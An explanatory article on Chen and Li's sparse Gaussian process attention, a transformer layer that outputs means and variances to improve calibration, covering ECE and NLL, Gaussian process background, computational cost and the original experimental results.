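# Yingzhen Li's work on calibrating transformers with sparse Gaussian processes

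## Calibration, transformers and Gaussian processes

Sparse Gaussian process attention (SGPA) is a modified attention layer for transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models and many image classifiers. Attention combines information from different parts of a transformer's input. A standard attention layer outputs one vector for each position in the input, while an SGPA layer outputs a mean and a variance for each number in that vector, so the network passes along an estimate of uncertainty with the prediction. Wenlong Chen and Yingzhen Li proposed the layer at Imperial College London in *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2023) because transformers were spreading into many applications while methods for measuring their uncertainty lagged behind, a concern wherever a confident mistake is harmful.

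The proposal fits Li's wider aim of using Bayesian methods to make machine learning reliable. These methods describe unknown quantities with probability distributions and update those distributions as data come in. In *Robust and Adaptive Deep Learning via Bayesian Principles*, a summary of this research, Li (2023) argued that models for healthcare and finance have to cope with conditions drastically different from those they were trained under.

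### Calibration and how to measure it

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer. The probability of the answer it picks is its confidence, and the classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

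The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts $n$ test predictions into $M$ bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

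Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. In 60 of them its confidence is 0.9, and 48 of those (80%) are right. In the other 40 its confidence is 0.6, and 26 (65%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the two errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values. A related measure, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap, here 0.10.

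The other score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which penalises a model for giving the true answer a low probability. For each example, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true answer. A probability of 0.9 gives an NLL of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Lower is better for both scores.

Most classifiers are also trained to minimise NLL, so it is surprising that they are miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier's confidence far exceeded its accuracy, whereas an older five-layer design was close to calibrated. They suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training NLL by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one of their training runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. Their explanation is probably incomplete. *The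 Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) cites theoretical results on simpler models in which calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows.

A low ECE on its own proves little. If 70% of a task's examples belong to class A and 30% to class B, a model that ignores its input and always predicts A with probability 0.7 has confidence 0.7, accuracy 0.7, and an ECE of zero. Chen and Li give this kind of model as a counterexample, as do Ferrer and Ramos (2024) in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*. NLL distinguishes it from a more accurate model. The constant model has an NLL of 0.61 per example, while a model that is right 95% of the time, always with confidence 0.9, has a worse ECE (0.05) but a far better NLL (0.22).

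NLL reflects the difference because it combines calibration with how well the probabilities separate one class from another. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished system and are useful only for finding out what to repair. That seems too strict for comparing research methods, where it helps to know whether calibration or class separation has changed. But ECE should be reported with accuracy or NLL.

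All these scores depend on the test data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are inputs that differ in kind from the training data, and there are two sorts, which need different tests. A blurred photograph of a cat still has a correct label, so one can measure accuracy and ECE as before and see how quickly they worsen. If a classifier has only animal classes, no label is correct for a photograph of a house number, and the best it can do is spread its probability widely so that a user can tell the input apart from ordinary ones.

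### Attention

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a network for translating text. It represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector; transformers for images do the same with patches of a picture. In a self-attention layer, three learned matrices turn each of these vectors into a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions. Its output at that position is an average of the values, with the most weight on those whose keys match the query best:

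$$F=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights for each query are positive and sum to 1. With two positions and scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the number of entries. With very large scores, the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one position. Small changes to the scores would then barely alter the weights, leaving little signal for training.

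A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own three matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with queries and keys of length 64. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and mixes them with one more learned matrix.

The formula does not indicate how familiar an input is. If a query matches none of the keys well, the softmax still produces weights that sum to 1, and the output is still a weighted average. The vector passed to the layers above does not indicate that the match was poor.

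### Gaussian processes

Gaussian processes do give such an indication. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The prior, which is the distribution before seeing any data, has a mean, usually zero, and a kernel $K(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. A common kernel is $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$. It equals 1 when the inputs are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the length $\ell$, so similar inputs tend to have similar outputs.

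Now suppose there are $N$ training inputs $X$ with observed outputs $y$, each equal to the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Conditioning the prior on these observations gives another GP, the posterior. Its mean and variance at a new input $x_*$ are

$$m(x_*)=K_{*X}\,(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y$$

$$v(x_*)=K_{**}-K_{*X}\,(K_{XX}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,K_{X*}$$

Here $K_{XX}$ is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, $K_{*X}$ is the row of kernel values between the new input and the training inputs, $K_{X*}$ is that row written as a column, and $K_{**}$ is the prior variance at the new input.

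An example with one data point shows how this behaves. Suppose the observed output is 2, the noise variance is 0.1 and the prior variance is 1. At the training input, the posterior mean is 1.82 and the variance is 0.09. At an input whose kernel value with the training input is 0.5, the mean is 0.91 and the variance is 0.77. Far away, where the kernel value is almost zero, the mean and variance return to their prior values of 0 and 1. Because $y$ does not appear in the second formula, the variance for a fixed kernel and noise level depends on where the training inputs lie, not on the outputs observed there.

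Exact Gaussian process regression is slow on large data sets because it requires inverting an $N\times N$ matrix for $N$ data points. This takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, or $10^{12}$ for 10,000 data points. Hensman, Fusi and Lawrence (2013) remark in *Gaussian Processes for Big Data* that the field traditionally considered anything over a few thousand data points a large data set. Classification is also difficult because class labels are not a function value plus Gaussian noise, so the exact formulas no longer apply.

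### Inducing points

Sparse Gaussian processes avoid both problems by using an approximation that replaces the training data with $M$ inducing points, a much smaller set of inputs $Z$ with function values $u$. The tutorial *Variational Inference in Sparse Gaussian Process Regression and Latent Variable Models* (2014) credits the idea to Snelson and Ghahramani and explains that it can work because a few points describe a nearly flat part of a function about as well as many do.

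Nobody observes the values $u$, so the method gives them a Gaussian distribution $q(u)$ with mean $m_u$ and covariance $S_u$, and learns both. This is a case of variational inference, which picks from a manageable family of distributions the one closest to the true posterior. In practice, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y\mid f)]-\text{KL}\bigl(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards fit to the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises $q(u)$ for straying from the prior $p(u)$. The sparse posterior at a new input then has the mean and variance

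$$m(x_*)=K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}m_u$$

$$v(x_*)=K_{**}-K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{Z*}+K_{*Z}K_{ZZ}^{-1}S_uK_{ZZ}^{-1}K_{Z*}$$

The variance is the prior variance, minus the reduction that would come from knowing the function exactly at the inducing points, plus a share of the remaining uncertainty about its values there. Far from all the inducing points, the last two terms vanish, leaving the prior variance.

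Only the $M\times M$ matrix $K_{ZZ}$ still has to be inverted, and the whole computation takes on the order of $NM^2+M^3$ operations. With 10,000 data points and 100 inducing points, that is about $10^8$ operations, roughly ten thousand times fewer than before.

How many inducing points are enough depends heavily on the number of input dimensions. Burt, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2020), in *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression*, proved that for the kernel above and $N$ data points with Gaussian-distributed inputs in $D$ dimensions, on the order of $(\log N)^D$ inducing points are enough for an arbitrarily close approximation. For 10,000 data points, $(\log N)^D$ is about 85 in two dimensions. In ten dimensions it is about four billion, far more than the number of data points, so the bound is not useful. The keys in an attention head typically have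 dozens of dimensions. The theorem gives an upper bound for regression with Gaussian noise, so a deep network may still get good results with few points, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Other ways to get uncertainty from a network

Chen and Li compared their layer with six existing methods.

- Temperature scaling uses held-out labelled data to choose a single number, then divides the scores entering the classifier's final softmax by it, which changes the confidence but never the predicted class.
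- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of the network at prediction time and averages the results of several passes.
- Mean-field variational inference gives every weight in the network its own independent Gaussian distribution and averages the predictions of networks sampled from these.
- The last-layer Laplace approximation trains a network as usual, then places a Gaussian around the weights of the final layer, wide in the directions where moving the weights hardly changes the training loss.
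- SNGP, short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, uses a GP as the output layer and constrains the earlier layers so that dissimilar inputs stay far apart on the way there.
- A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks whose predictions one averages.

Temperature scaling takes the least compute of these methods and, according to Mattei and Loureiro, is the most popular way to calibrate a classifier, so there has to be a good reason to use a method that needs more. Other methods have the best chance of improving on it with OOD data, because Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the test data. Deep ensembles don't use held-out data, but five networks take five times as much compute to train and run as one.

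### Why distributions over weights disappointed

The standard Bayesian treatment of a neural network puts a prior on its weights, computes a posterior from the training data and averages predictions over it. The exact calculation is intractable, so researchers approximate it, for instance with the mean-field and Laplace methods above. Early results for transformers were poor. In *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) trained small transformers on handwritten digits (MNIST), part-of-speech labelling and synthetic data. They trained some in the ordinary way and others with distributions over the weights.

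| Method | Digits: accuracy | Digits: ECE | Parts of speech: accuracy | Parts of speech: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9% | 0.022 | 97.1% | 0.030 |
| Variational inference over weights | 10.1% | 0.097 | 87.1% | 0.052 |
| Laplace approximation, all weights | 97.2% | 0.035 | 95.9% | 0.048 |
| Distribution over attention weights (Dirichlet) | 97.4% | 0.031 | 96.8% | 0.029 |

Both weight-based methods lost accuracy and calibration. The 10.1% on digits is what random guessing would achieve, which looks more like failed training than a limit in principle. But Cinquin and colleagues tried several shapes for the approximate posterior, and the results fell short with all of them. Chen and Li also cite theoretical work, some of it co-written by Li, which confirms that mean-field inference over weights tends to underfit.

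The prior was part of the problem. Cinquin and colleagues looked at how the weights of ordinarily trained transformers are distributed and chose new priors to match. This improved the likelihood in nearly every case, but not by enough to make the method competitive. They also sampled untrained networks from the original priors and measured how widely these spread their probability over the ten digits. Some had an entropy of around 1, where complete uncertainty would give 2.3, so the prior favoured some digits over others without any evidence. They hypothesise that the relationship between a transformer's weights and its predictions is too complex for anyone to choose a sensible prior on the weights. People have beliefs about functions, for example that similar inputs should get similar outputs, but it is hard to work out what those beliefs imply for one entry of a query matrix.

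Their own remedy, shown in the last row of the table, was to move the distribution from the learned weights to the attention weights, the numbers that come out of the softmax. This avoided the collapse but brought no clear gain over ordinary training, with calibration slightly better on parts of speech and worse on digits. Chen and Li objected that the tests used only simple data and shallow networks, and that the learned distribution over attention weights was shared across all inputs, which may be too restrictive for harder problems. They moved the distribution one step further, to the outputs of the attention heads, where a weighted sum of values already resembles the mean of a sparse Gaussian process.

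## How sparse Gaussian process attention works

### Attention as the mean of a Gaussian process

SGPA starts from kernel attention, which uses a kernel to weight the values. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, pointed out that softmax attention already does something similar. The exponential of each query-key score acts as a kernel, which the softmax then normalises. They tried other kernels in place of the exponential but kept the normalisation. Chen and Li drop it, which leaves

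$$F=K_{qk}\,v$$

Each entry of the matrix $K_{qk}$ is the kernel value for one query and one key. For images, Chen and Li use the RBF kernel, the distance-based kernel described earlier, with a separate length-scale $\ell$ for each dimension. Without normalisation, a query far from every key gets weights near 0.

The mean of a sparse GP, $K_{XZ}K_{ZZ}^{-1}m_u$, has almost the same form as the output of kernel attention. Chen and Li make the two formulas identical by using the queries as the inputs $X$ and the keys as the inducing points $Z$, and defining the values as $v=K_{ZZ}^{-1}m_u$. Each column of $v$ gives one output dimension, so a head with 32 outputs corresponds to 32 GPs with the same kernel.

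This is a change of variables that works for any values, because one can always set $m_u=K_{ZZ}v$. It does not show that a trained transformer was doing Bayesian inference, and it does not supply a variance, since the covariance $S_u$ does not appear in the mean. With a single key and a prior variance of 1, changing $S_u$ from 0.1 to 0.5 leaves the mean the same everywhere but raises the variance at the key from 0.1 to 0.5. In *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation*, Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2025) match the same attention output to an exact GP, where the variance depends on an assumed noise level. The mean is compatible with many variances, so SGPA has to learn extra parameters from data.

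### Why queries and keys share a projection

A GP's kernel is a covariance, so it must be symmetric, and no weighted sum of the function's values can have a negative variance. Ordinary attention guarantees neither property. *Transformers are Deep Infinite-Dimensional Non-Mercer Binary Kernel Machines* (2021) proves that dot-product attention can learn any asymmetric indefinite kernel, where "indefinite" means that some weighted sums would have negative variance.

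The asymmetry arises because a transformer computes queries and keys with different matrices. Suppose two tokens are the numbers 1 and 2, and the query matrix multiplies by 1 while the key matrix multiplies by 2. The first token's query is 1 and the second token's key is 4, so with a length-scale of 1 their RBF kernel value is 0.01. But the second token's query and the first token's key are both 2, so their kernel value is 1. These cannot both be the covariance between the same two function values. Using one matrix for queries and keys removes the conflict, and in self-attention it also makes each token's query and key the same vector.

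Sharing the two matrices makes attention mutual. If a pronoun puts a large weight on the noun it refers to, the noun must put the same weight on the pronoun. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) and Bui and colleagues both argue that this restricts what the model can represent, and later versions use separate matrices. But Tsai and colleagues found little difference between shared and separate matrices with the exponential kernel. Sharing lowered a translation score (BLEU, higher is better) from 33.98 to 33.78 and slightly improved a measure of next-word prediction (perplexity, lower is better) from 24.10 to 24.01. Their models still normalised the weights, so the result may not apply exactly to SGPA.

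### Why the standard version fails

The obvious way to add a variance is to give each output dimension $d$ its own covariance matrix $S_d$ and use the sparse GP formula:

$$\Sigma_d=K_{qq}+K_{qk}\bigl(K_{kk}^{-1}S_dK_{kk}^{-1}-K_{kk}^{-1}\bigr)K_{kq}$$

Chen and Li call this standard SGPA. In an ordinary sparse GP, the inducing points stay fixed after training, so their kernel matrix only needs to be inverted once. In self-attention, the keys depend on the current input, so each sequence of $T$ tokens needs a new $T\times T$ inversion in every head, which takes on the order of $T^3$ operations. Going from 64 tokens to 512 multiplies that number by 512. The matrix $S_d$ must also change with the keys, and Chen and Li suggest computing its entries from the input with another learned projection.

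Another problem is that the kernel no longer ties the variance to how similar the input is to the training data. Because queries and keys are the same vectors, $K_{qk}K_{kk}^{-1}$ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to $\Sigma_d=S_d$, so the variance is whatever the learned projection outputs. The inverse remains in the training objective, so training still takes a lot of computation.

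Standard SGPA also fits the data badly. In preliminary tests on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 64.4%, against 77.9% for the decoupled version that Chen and Li adopted. An intermediate version they tested, which kept the standard mean but computed the variance from a fixed set of keys, reached 75.1%. So most of the improvement came from changing the variance and the training penalty that goes with it.

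### Input-dependent and global keys

The decoupled version, which Chen and Li simply call SGPA, uses two sets of keys in each head. Input-dependent keys $k_a$ come from the current sequence, as in ordinary attention. Global keys $k_g$ are learned during training and are the same for every sequence. Adapting a method that Salimbeni, Cheng and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Orthogonally Decoupled Variational Gaussian Processes*, Chen and Li compute the mean and covariance of each output dimension as

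$$m=K_{qk_a}v_a-K_{qk_g}K_{k_gk_g}^{-1}K_{k_gk_a}v_a+K_{qk_g}v_g$$

$$\Sigma=K_{qq}+K_{qk_g}K_{k_gk_g}^{-1}\bigl(S_g-K_{k_gk_g}\bigr)K_{k_gk_g}^{-1}K_{k_gq}$$

The first term of the mean is kernel attention, with values $v_a$ computed from the input. The second subtracts the part of the first that can be reconstructed from its outputs at the global keys. The third adds a learned function with its own values $v_g$. At a global key, the first two terms cancel, so the mean depends only on the third.

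The covariance has the usual sparse GP form but depends only on the global keys, their learned covariance $S_g$ and the queries, so the current sequence affects it only through the queries. The matrix to invert is now $M\times M$, where $M$ is the number of global keys. This matrix is the same for every sequence, so after training it needs to be inverted only once for all predictions.

The user chooses the number of global keys. Chen and Li found that a number on the order of the average sequence length divided by the number of heads is usually enough. They used 32 per head for CIFAR10, where each image becomes 64 tokens, and 5 per head for CoLA, a set of English sentences labelled as acceptable or not. For IMDB film reviews of up to 512 tokens, they used 50.

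### A worked example

Take a sequence with one token and a head with one global key at distance $r$ from the token's query. The kernel is RBF with variance and length-scale 1, and $S_g=0.1$, $v_a=2$ and $v_g=1$. The token's query equals its own key, so their kernel value is 1. If $\kappa=\exp(-r^2/2)$ is the kernel value between the query and the global key, the formulas become

$$m=2-2\kappa^2+\kappa,\qquad \Sigma=1-0.9\,\kappa^2$$

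| Distance $r$ | Kernel value $\kappa$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 1.00 |

When the token coincides with the global key, the variance is the learned 0.1. By distance 3 it has risen back to the prior variance of 1, and it stays there at greater distances. The layer can therefore distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, but beyond that distance the variance doesn't show how unfamiliar a token is.

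Far from the data, the mean of an ordinary GP returns to its prior value of 0. Here the mean settles near 2, the value computed from the token, because the token's own key is always included. The mean therefore still gives a definite answer for an unusual input, and only the variance indicates that the answer is doubtful.

For text, however, Chen and Li use an exponential kernel, $\exp(x\cdot x')$ when all scales are 1, whose prior variance, $\exp(\lVert x\rVert^2)$, grows with the length of the vector. Suppose the global key is a vector of length 1, again with $S_g=0.1$, and compare two queries at distance 1 from it: the zero vector, and a vector twice as long as the key in the same direction. The RBF kernel gives both a variance of 0.67. The exponential kernel gives the zero vector a variance of 0.65 and the longer vector a variance of about 35. A high variance in a text model may therefore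 reflect a long vector rather than an unfamiliar one.

### From one layer to a prediction

An SGPA transformer stacks several of these layers. Before each layer, a small neural network transforms the token vectors, and the shared projection turns them into queries and keys. The global keys pass through the same network and projection, so both kinds of key lie in the same space. Each head then computes its means and covariances.

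The next layer takes numbers as input, not a distribution, and passing a Gaussian through a nonlinear network does not give another Gaussian. SGPA therefore draws a random sample by adding Gaussian noise, scaled to the covariance, to the mean. It then mixes the heads' outputs as an ordinary transformer would and passes the result to the next layer. High variance in an early layer therefore affects every layer above it.

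Each pass through the network gives one set of class probabilities, and Chen and Li average ten passes for each prediction. Suppose a class gets a probability of 0.99 in five passes and 0.5 in the other five. The average is about 0.75, well below the 0.99 that a single pass might have given. With only ten passes, the average still varies from one run to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 if the two outcomes are equally likely on each pass.

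Each weight in the small networks and the projections is still a single number, as in an ordinary transformer, and is treated as a parameter of the GP kernel. Chen and Li therefore do not need to choose a prior over the weights, but their method also does not account for uncertainty about them.

### The training objective

Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a quantity that cannot exceed the log-probability of the training labels under the model. For a network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer it is

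$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(Y\mid F^{L})\bigr]-\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_q\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(q(u^{l,h})\,\|\,p(u^{l,h})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The two terms play the same roles as in an ordinary sparse GP. The fit to the labels $Y$ now depends on the sampled output $F^L$ of the last layer, and Chen and Li estimate it with one random pass per training sequence. The penalty is now a sum over heads, where $u^{l,h}$ stands for the function's values at one head's keys. For one output dimension of a head it is

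$$\tfrac12\Bigl[v_a^{\top}\bigl(K_{k_ak_a}-K_{k_ak_g}K_{k_gk_g}^{-1}K_{k_gk_a}\bigr)v_a+v_g^{\top}K_{k_gk_g}v_g+\text{tr}\bigl(S_gK_{k_gk_g}^{-1}\bigr)+\log\frac{|K_{k_gk_g}|}{|S_g|}-M\Bigr]$$

In the example above, this penalty is 1.20 when the token is at the global key, 2.47 at distance 1 and 3.20 at distance 3. Setting $S_g$ to 0.1 instead of the prior variance of 1 adds 0.70 to each total, so the network reduces its uncertainty only where that improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. The totals differ because of the term in $v_a$, which shrinks as the token approaches a global key. The penalty therefore favors global keys that lie near the tokens, which fits Chen and Li's description of them as a summary of the training set.

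For images, Chen and Li first trained a kernel-attention network in the ordinary way for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They then trained with the ELBO for 500 more epochs, starting from that network's weights.

### What the model leaves out

Chen and Li note that SGPA uses a different mean function for each sequence, because part of the mean comes from that sequence's own keys. SGPA can express uncertainty about each sequence but cannot fully represent how errors on different sequences are related. For example, a user could not rely on it for the probability that a classifier is wrong about two similar scans at once. Chen and Li found that this may not matter much for classifying texts or images one at a time.

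They also warn that the mean may be unreliable when a test sequence contains tokens far from those seen in training, because the neural network that computes the values $v_a$ was not trained on such tokens. But they argue that the variance still rises, as the example shows, because it depends on distance from the global keys.

That defence works only if the kernel's distances reflect how similar the inputs are. The kernel is a deep kernel, which compares vectors after a neural network has transformed them, and Chen and Li concede that it is unclear what similarity such a kernel measures. If the network maps an unfamiliar input close to a global key, the variance will be low and the output confident. The ELBO does not prevent this. Chen and Li suggest borrowing the constraint from SNGP that keeps dissimilar inputs apart, at least for data where ordinary distance is meaningful, but they leave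 the problem open for other data.

### What it costs to run

For one head, a batch of $B$ sequences with $T$ tokens each, and $M$ global keys, Chen and Li give these orders of magnitude:

| Method | Time | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $BT^2$ | none |
| Standard SGPA | $BT^3$ | $T^2$ |
| Decoupled SGPA | $BT^2M+M^3$ | $M^2$ |

How much decoupling reduces computation depends on the data. With 512 tokens and 50 global keys, the main term falls from about 134 million ($T^3$) to about 13 million ($T^2M$). On CIFAR10, with 64 tokens and 32 global keys, it only halves.

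The $T^2M$ term comes from computing the full covariance between all pairs of tokens. The second term of this covariance has the form $K_{qk_g}A\,K_{k_gq}$, where $A$ is an $M\times M$ matrix. Multiplying $K_{qk_g}$ by $A$ takes about $TM^2$ operations, and combining the result with $K_{k_gq}$ for all $T^2$ pairs takes another $T^2M$. But when Chen and Li draw samples, they keep only the diagonal, which contains the variance of each token. This avoids factorising the full covariance, which would again require on the order of $T^3$ operations. The diagonal has $T$ entries, each a sum of $M$ products, so the last step takes only $TM$ operations and the total falls to about $TM^2$. For 512 tokens and 50 global keys, that is 1.3 million operations per output dimension instead of 13 million.

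The code achieves this saving only if it never builds the full matrix. Computing the mean still requires comparing every token with every other, so the layer as a whole remains quadratic in $T$. Keeping only the diagonal also discards the covariance between tokens in the same sequence, so the noise is independent for each token.

Chen and Li timed their implementation on a single Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. They measured prediction time for one batch with ten passes and compared it with Monte Carlo dropout.

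| Task | Comparison method | SGPA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, training epoch | 30.6 s (ordinary training) | 138.6 s | 4.5 |
| CoLA, training epoch | 17.8 s (ordinary training) | 20.1 s | 1.1 |
| CIFAR10, prediction | 0.234 s (dropout) | 0.986 s | 4.2 |
| CoLA, prediction | 1.839 s (dropout) | 2.358 s | 1.3 |

The overhead is small on CoLA, with 5 global keys per head, and large on CIFAR10, with 32. Halving the number on CIFAR10 to 16 reduced the time per epoch only to 109.3 seconds, so a large part of the extra time does not depend on the number of global keys. Accuracy stayed at 77.9%, but NLL rose from 0.697 to 0.726.

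At these speeds, training a single SGPA model on the full CIFAR10 schedule takes about 20 hours. An ordinary network takes 5, so a deep ensemble of five would take about 25, only slightly longer than SGPA. SGPA is probably slower than the ensemble at making predictions, since the ensemble needs five ordinary passes per prediction and even ten dropout passes take less than a quarter of SGPA's time.

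Longer sequences are even harder for SGPA. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed single attention layers on random inputs of 64 to 4,096 tokens in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, which proposes a linear-time alternative. SGPA's running time rose steeply from about 500 tokens, and beyond 1,024 it ran out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card, while ordinary attention ran at every length. Some of this may be due to the implementation. In their set-up, storing one $T\times T$ matrix for every sequence and head takes only about 1 GB at 2,048 tokens, so the program must have been storing many for each. Code that kept only the diagonal of the covariance might handle longer inputs.

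## What the original experiments found

### The set-up

Chen and Li tested SGPA on small transformers, all trained from scratch.

| Data set | Task | Training examples | Attention layers | Heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Photographs, 10 classes | 45,000 | 5 or 6 | 4 |
| CIFAR100 | Photographs, 100 classes | 45,000 | 6 | 4 |
| IMDB | Film reviews, positive or negative | 35,000 | 1 | 8 |
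| CoLA | English sentences, acceptable or not | 7,262 | 2 | 4 |
| ZINC | Molecules, one numerical property | 10,000 | 8 | 8 |

The results are averages over five runs of each experiment, or three for ZINC. The experiments include softmax attention only with ordinary training. The other comparison methods all use kernel attention, as SGPA does, so the differences between these methods come from how they handle uncertainty. "Plain kernel attention" below means kernel attention with ordinary training.

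Chen and Li trained the image models without SGPA for 600 epochs and kept the version with the best accuracy on held-out images. Guo and colleagues found that accuracy can keep improving while NLL gets worse, so choosing by accuracy tends to pick an overconfident network. This probably makes the models without SGPA look worse than they need to.

### Two ways to compute the calibration error

In September 2025 Chen and Li revised the paper and recomputed expected calibration error (ECE), so its current figures are not comparable with those in the 2023 conference version. They explain on their code page, *Sparse Gaussian Process Attention* (Chen and Li, 2023), that the original script compared probabilities with labels for every class. The revised figures use only the class the model picked, which is the usual definition.

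The difference is large when there are many classes. Suppose a ten-class model always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99 and is right 79% of the time. The usual ECE is 0.20. Under the old definition, the chosen class accounts for a tenth of the probabilities, so its gap of 0.20 contributes 0.02. The other nine classes have an average probability of 0.001 but are correct 2.3% of the time, which contributes another 0.02. The total is 0.04, a fifth of the usual figure. With 100 classes, it would be 0.004.

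With two classes, the definitions are equivalent. If one class has a probability of 0.9, the other has 0.1, so any error in the first is matched by an equal error in the second. The figures for IMDB and CoLA, which have two classes, therefore stayed the same, while the ECE of plain kernel attention on CIFAR10 rose from 0.033 to 0.208.

The revision also changed one ranking. On CIFAR10 without data augmentation, SGPA originally had a slightly lower ECE than a deep ensemble (0.0100 against 0.0110), but it now has a higher one (0.0589 against 0.0504). Chen and Li did not recompute the maximum calibration error.

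### Results on ordinary test data

These are the main results on test data of the same kind as the training data, without data augmentation. For CoLA, the accuracy column gives the Matthews correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100, so a perfect classifier scores 100 and random guessing scores about 0.

| Data set | Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Softmax attention | 88.1% | 0.0548 | 0.327 |
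| IMDB | Plain kernel attention | 88.2% | 0.0519 | 0.320 |
| IMDB | Monte Carlo dropout | 88.2% | 0.0285 | 0.299 |
| IMDB | Last-layer Laplace | 88.2% | 0.1905 | 0.437 |
| IMDB | SGPA | 88.8% | 0.0215 | 0.282 |
| CIFAR10 | Plain kernel attention | 78.1% | 0.2082 | 1.340 |
| CIFAR10 | SGPA | 77.9% | 0.0589 | 0.697 |
| CoLA | Plain kernel attention | 26.1 | 0.2643 | 2.008 |
| CoLA | Monte Carlo dropout | 26.4 | 0.2113 | 0.912 |
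| CoLA | Last-layer Laplace | 26.0 | 0.0241 | 0.602 |
| CoLA | SGPA | 27.2 | 0.2076 | 0.907 |

SGPA is much better calibrated than plain kernel attention on IMDB and CIFAR10, at almost the same accuracy. On CIFAR10, its ECE is less than a third of plain kernel attention's and its NLL is about half. On CIFAR100, NLL similarly falls from 4.39 with plain kernel attention to 2.56 with SGPA, while accuracy is 52.2% and 53.0% respectively. Plain kernel attention is right about half the time on CIFAR100, but its overconfidence makes its NLL only slightly better than the 4.61 of a model that gives each of the 100 classes a probability of 0.01.

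SGPA's advantage over dropout is smaller. On IMDB the two methods' ECEs differ by 0.007, about one standard error of the difference, so five runs are too few to tell which is better calibrated. SGPA's lower NLL is somewhat stronger evidence in its favour. On CoLA the two are nearly tied on both measures.

Temperature scaling gave the same NLL and ECE on IMDB as no scaling, to four decimal places. This is odd because the plain network was clearly miscalibrated and Chen and Li had 5,000 held-out reviews on which to choose a better temperature. The IMDB results are therefore weak evidence of how SGPA compares with a well-fitted temperature. Chen and Li did not try temperature scaling on CoLA.

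SGPA remains badly calibrated on CoLA. Its ECE of 0.2076 means that confidence and accuracy differ by about 21 percentage points on average, whereas the Laplace method reduces the gap to about 2 points with nearly the same classification score. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a model that always gave "acceptable" a probability of 0.7 would have an NLL of about 0.61, compared with 0.907 for SGPA. The Laplace method is the only one with a lower NLL than this constant model, and the difference is small.

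But the Laplace method is unreliable. Although it does well on CoLA, it has by far the highest ECE of any method on IMDB film reviews, almost four times that of the plain network it started from. SGPA does best on IMDB.

On the ZINC molecule data, SGPA did better than plain kernel attention but not clearly better than dropout. Its mean absolute error was 0.434, compared with 0.519 for plain kernel attention and 0.439 for dropout, but dropout had a slightly better NLL (0.926 against 0.932).

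### The case against mean-field inference

Mean-field variational inference is well calibrated on the image data, but Chen and Li argue that this is not enough because the method loses too much accuracy. Their extreme example is a constant model, which makes the same prediction for every input and still has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

Mean-field inference reached 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR10, about six points below SGPA, and 41.2% on CIFAR100, twelve points below. Its correlation score on CoLA was 21.1, the lowest of all the methods.

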